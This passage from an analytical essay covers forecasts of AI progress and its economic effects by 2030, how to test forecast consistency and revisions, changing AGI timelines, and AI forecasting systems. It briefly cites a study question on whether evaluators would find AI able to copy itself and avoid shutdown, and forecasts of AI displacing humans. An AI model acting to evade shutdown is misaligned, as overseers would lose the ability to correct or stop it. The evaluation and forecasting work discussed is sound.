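| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The first three economic quantities all rise as AI progress gets faster. Suppose someone turns them into milestones for 2030: AI assistance for at least 12% of working hours, at least 4.5% of electricity going to AI, and productivity growth of at least 2.4%. The median forecasts that assume no particular scenario fall short of all three, so a reader would expect all three to be missed. The medians for the moderate and rapid scenarios exceed all three. If AI progress turns out moderate, which the economists on average considered most likely, the reader will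 probably be wrong about all three milestones together.

These answers are consistent. A median forecast that assumes no particular scenario is not the average of the medians for each scenario, and a sizeable chance of slow progress can keep it below a threshold that the moderate scenario would pass. But the single figure doesn't show how much the forecast depends on the pace of AI progress.

Forecasts of unemployment hardly change between the AI progress scenarios, so a milestone about the unemployment rate would be more independent of the others on the list. Other labor statistics are more sensitive to AI progress. The median economist expected 61.5% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 59.3% if it is rapid. Economic growth from 2025 to 2029 would average 3.3% a year under rapid progress, compared with 2.5% when no assumption is made about AI progress.

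The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, yet their overall growth forecast was close to the recent rate of 2.4%. The reason they wrote most often was that major inventions take a long time to spread. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips, any of which could hold back several economic milestones at once, whatever happens in AI.

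The pace of AI is only one of the common causes of error. Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed about long-run outcomes mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. Tom Cunningham, another economist, had argued the opposite. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' combined 80% range for annual growth through 2029 was 1.2% to 6.4%, wider than the 0.7% to 4.6% they gave without that assumption. The survey supports Karger and colleagues for this group, provided respondents pictured roughly the same world when they read "rapid".

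A conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of AI progress either, because a world with rapid progress probably differs from a slow one in other ways, such as how much companies invest or how governments regulate. Karger and colleagues make this point about their own estimates. This matters little for predicting which milestones arrive together, but it could mislead a minister who reads the difference between two columns as the result of speeding up AI.

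Conditional questions can also show where forecasters disagree. Soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The measure was effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

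The groups then answered the same question assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. The original gap may have arisen because the experts already expected AI to manage such projects soon and the superforecasters doubted it. Assuming instead that AI had beaten people on a set of day-long research tasks gave both groups little new information, since many of them already expected that by 2027.

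With so few participants, one or two changed answers could easily shift these medians. The two groups differed far more on another set of questions. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher answers when they assumed that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but this didn't close the gap. The experts generally thought that such acceleration meant AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that. On a list of such events, the two groups would therefore disagree about nearly every item even if they agreed about the speed of AI.

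## Testing and correcting 2030 forecasts before 2030

Some errors in a forecast for 2030 can be found before then, because a forecaster's probabilities have to be consistent with each other and any revisions have to follow certain rules. These checks are useful to someone who needs to use a 20% forecast now and can't wait four years to learn whether the forecaster was any good.

### Whether the answers fit together

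The chance that a milestone has been reached by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. An event also can't be less likely than another event that would guarantee it. A plant that makes hydrogen for under $2 a kilogram also makes it for under $3, so it is inconsistent to give the $2 milestone a 20% chance and the $3 milestone 15%.

ESPAI's dates for all occupations are decades later than its dates for all tasks, which breaks this second rule. Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, but the survey assigned them at random, so if everyone's beliefs had followed the rule, the two groups' average curves would have too, apart from sampling error. The gap also appeared in 2022, when the 50% dates were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations, calculated from the changes that Grace and colleagues report.

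A set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability can be improved without knowing what will happen. The 2023 survey's curves give a 50% chance for tasks by 2047, but a little under 20% for occupations. Replacing both figures with 35% gives a better total Brier score whatever the outcome.

| In 2047, machines can do | Score for 50% and 20% | Score for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither all tasks nor all occupations | 0.29 | 0.245 |
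| All occupations but not all tasks | 0.89 | 0.545 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.845 |

The repair doesn't show which of the original answers was closer to the truth, and 35% could be badly wrong. Passing the test proves even less, because someone who gives every milestone a 1% chance for every year up to 2100 is also consistent.

Answers can also be logically consistent but hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected the METR time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, which at the seven-month pace would happen by autumn 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030 instead implies that each doubling will soon take two and a half years or more. A slowdown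 is possible, and the two medians may come from different people, but an expert who gave both answers should be able to explain why progress would slow.

### How much a forecast should move

A well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should not be predictable. A forecaster who gives cheap hydrogen a 20% chance by 2030 but expects to say 30% next year has a reason to say 30% now.

The size of the changes matters as well as their direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence comes in. To see why, take one revision from p to p′. Movement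 minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

A forecaster who gives a probability of p expects no change on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so the expected sum of squared changes over the question's whole life is p(1 − p), or 0.16 for an initial forecast of 20%.

Few forecasts will have squared changes that add up to nearly 0.16, because that figure is an average over two very different outcomes. Suppose A's 20% for the next four years reflects a constant risk, and A revises it once a year. If no cheap hydrogen appears, the forecast falls to 15%, 11%, 5% and then 0%, and the squared changes add up to only 0.01. If it appears in the first year, the forecast jumps from 20% to 100%, which gives 0.64. A comment on the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*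 makes the same point about a 50% risk spread evenly over ten years, where the typical weekly change is about a tenth of a percentage point. A long run of small downward revisions is therefore no sign of bad forecasting, even though someone who knew the milestone wouldn't arrive could have predicted each one.

For the same reason, a single forecast rarely gives enough evidence to conclude that a forecaster fails the test. If expected movement is 0.16, the chance that actual movement exceeds 3.2 is at most 5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. Reaching 3.2 would take 80 swings of 20 percentage points each. Augenblick and Rabin can lower such limits somewhat, but they also show that one forecast can never fail the test by moving too little.

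The test works better on many forecasts together. The analyst subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement for each forecast and checks whether the average difference is zero. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) also sets out this procedure. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the test unless total movement is at least 3. If each forecast moves by 0.16, that requires about 19 forecasts followed to their outcomes. In data on nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, they found that forecasters moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. People who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so it seems to be a habit. Prices on a large sports betting market passed the test after the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

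Careless reporting can look like overreaction. If each stated probability includes random noise of about 5 points, every revision adds 0.005 to the total. Monthly revisions over four years then add 0.24, more than the 0.16 that the evidence should produce. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests AI agents, warns of this problem. The noise also affects the paper's other test, of whether high probabilities tend to fall afterwards and low ones to rise.

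### Dates that kept moving

Most published revisions to AI forecasts change the dates. Portfolio gives ESPAI's date for a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The equivalent date for all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

The field may have kept adjusting too little, but if each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction one time in four. The limit on movement also doesn't apply to dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of revisions to an expected value could be normal for some rational person, because nothing fixes how wide a range of values that person thought possible. A 12-year shift is enormous for someone who was sure of the date to within five years, but modest for a survey whose curve takes 79 years to climb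 from 20% to 80%. Median dates also move later when a milestone fails to arrive, even without other news, so their movement should be partly predictable.

Each ESPAI round also surveyed a new sample, with 352 people in 2016 and then 738, 2,778 and 1,580 in later rounds. Some of the change in forecasts could therefore come from changes in who was publishing in AI. The revisions also all respond to one trend. If AI progress has sped up since 2022, thousands of researchers will have moved their dates earlier for the same reason, so their agreement adds little evidence that the new dates are right.

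LEAP avoids the sampling problem by questioning the same people twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down. The net shift was small, given nine months of rapid progress in AI. It was also only one revision, the respondents had read the same news, and nobody will ever resolve the question.

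The AI Futures Project's forecasters have changed their dates much more often. The table shows two members' median forecasts of the year when AI will at least match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, according to the project and its April 2026 update.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
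| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates moved earlier again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance of such AI before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

The move later and then earlier was not necessarily an overreaction, since the rest of the field moved in much the same way. Wiblin (2026) describes how expected timelines became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then longer than before in the second half of the year. Large changes in dates can also correspond to acceptable changes in probability. If someone's probability of AGI by the end of 2030 goes from 65% to 50% and then to 80%, their median might move by years each time, but the squared changes in probability add up to 0.11, well below the total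 of 0.23 they should have expected before the question resolved.

The reasons for the changes are more informative. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their forecasts had put the chance of this below 4%, even when based on the assumptions of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress.

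That 4% is a far better test than any of the dates, because it was a probability for something the group could check within months. The forecast did poorly if METR's estimate is right. But METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

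Zvi thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of development. He asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain. If he is right, those revisions were predictable and the earlier forecasts were at fault. But it is easy to call a revision predictable after it has happened, so a critic who wants to show that revisions are predictable should write down next quarter's in advance.

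### Questions that would move a 2030 forecast

An organizer can look in advance for uncertain early events that would change a forecaster's mind. Suppose A gives a 25% chance that a company will have signed contracts by the end of 2027 to build a suitable hydrogen plant. A would raise the forecast for cheap hydrogen by 2030 from 20% to 50% if it has, and lower it to 10% if not. These are consistent with the current forecast, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. The expected squared change in the forecast is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03, so the answer to the contract question would remove, on average, about 19% of A's uncertainty, measured as the variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

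Between April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people search for questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Half were experts worried about AI and half were sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the search and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

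One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated before accepting the theory, and the worried group would have been reassured if several years passed without them. Yet the answer was expected to narrow the typical gap between the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

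At least half of each group found a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as learning the truth about the catastrophe. The institute illustrates this with a worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%.

It isn't very surprising that the questions did so little to narrow the disagreement. Both groups already gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, so another benchmark record didn't much surprise either of them. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The institute also points out that if a single question could be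 expected to settle much of the dispute, the two groups would already disagree less.

A 2030 milestone should be easier to forecast from early events than a catastrophe by 2100, because those events are closer to it. One promising indicator is whether AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. In the pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, superforecasters raised their probability of a sharp acceleration in AI progress from 8% to 18% when they assumed that it had. An organizer should also ask how the indicators relate to each other. The adversarial collaboration didn't, so when several of its questions resolve together in 2030, nobody will know how much the combined results should have changed the participants' forecasts.

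### Correcting the numbers

If a forecaster has a long enough record, an analyst can fit the recalibration line to it and adjust new forecasts accordingly. For example, if a panel's 20% forecasts for AI benchmarks came true half the time, the simplest correction is to multiply the odds by four, which turns every 20% into 50%.

Using the record of AI forecasts to correct hydrogen forecasts would be a mistake. XPT participants expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much on green hydrogen, so the correction would move hydrogen forecasts in the wrong direction. If the true chance of cheap hydrogen by 2030 is 5%, raising a forecast from 20% to 50% increases the avoidable part of the expected Brier score from 0.02 to 0.20. The same error can occur within AI, where forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low and some forecasts of economic effects too high.

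Correcting forecasts for a past bias also assumes that the bias will continue. Panelists who underestimated progress in 2025 have read about their error, and many have already moved their dates, so an analyst who shifts their new forecasts again may be correcting the same error twice. Milestones on one list depend on the same trends, so a record of 20 outcomes from one period may mostly reflect how fast AI happened to progress in those years. It seems wise to apply only part of the correction, and less of it when the outcomes are few or closely related.

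Another remedy is to start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and adjust from there. This helps people who have thought only about the details of their own case, but someone has to choose the class. In the institute's study, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Both starting points are based on real records, but they lead to opposite conclusions. For a 2030 milestone, a sensible check is to try three or four classes and see how much the answer depends on the choice. If cost targets for new energy technologies suggest 10% and cost targets for solar panels suggest 50%, the base rate depends too much on the choice of class to be of much help.

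A third correction is for group forecasts, which averaging makes too cautious if the members hold different evidence. Analysts often move the average closer to 0% or 100%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1. For the earlier pair of forecasters, who started at even odds and each reached 80%, the right multiplier is 2 if their evidence was separate and 1 if it was the same.

Multiplying the log-odds of a crowd's forecast by 1.5 changes 20% to 11%. That is reasonable if everyone started from even odds and found reasons for doubt. But if they all started from a base rate of 5% and each found evidence that raised it to 20%, the evidence points upwards, and applying the same multiplier to the distance from 5% gives 35%. Pushing forecasts towards 0% tends to improve a crowd's score on questions where the status quo usually holds. But on the XPT's question about the MATH benchmark,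 it would have cut the superforecasters' probability for the actual outcome from 9.3% to about 3%.

### AI forecasters

AI systems might make better forecasts of 2030 than people do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were all statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning.

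ForecastBench has two types of question. "Dataset" questions ask about regularly published figures such as share prices or interest rates, and AI matched superforecasters on these in May. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Good Judgment had argued against talk of parity in April, when superforecasters still led clearly on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. That argument was no longer persuasive three months later, but Good Judgment's criticisms of the design have held up better. The superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure in 2024, without working in teams or being able to update their answers. About eight people answered each question, where Good Judgment would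 normally use at least 16. AI developers now also know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

For 2030 milestones, the larger difficulty is the long horizon. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those with known outcomes had short horizons. Skill at finding the latest figures and extending them by a month helps less over four years, and a technology that doesn't exist yet has no figures to extend. In the XPT, short-run accuracy was almost no guide to whose long-range views to trust, and there is no evidence yet that AI forecasters are different. Systems built on a few similar models, trained on much the same text, may also make the same mistakes, so a forecast that ten of them agree on could be little more reliable than a forecast from one.

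AI forecasters are much easier to test before 2030 than human ones. An organizer can ask a system about a thousand related milestones, more than any human panel would have the patience to answer, and find all the contradictions among its probabilities. The organizer can also repeat the questions every week and compare how much the probabilities move with how much the system's uncertainty falls. Asking each question twice on the same day, in separate sessions with the same information, would show how much of the movement is noise.
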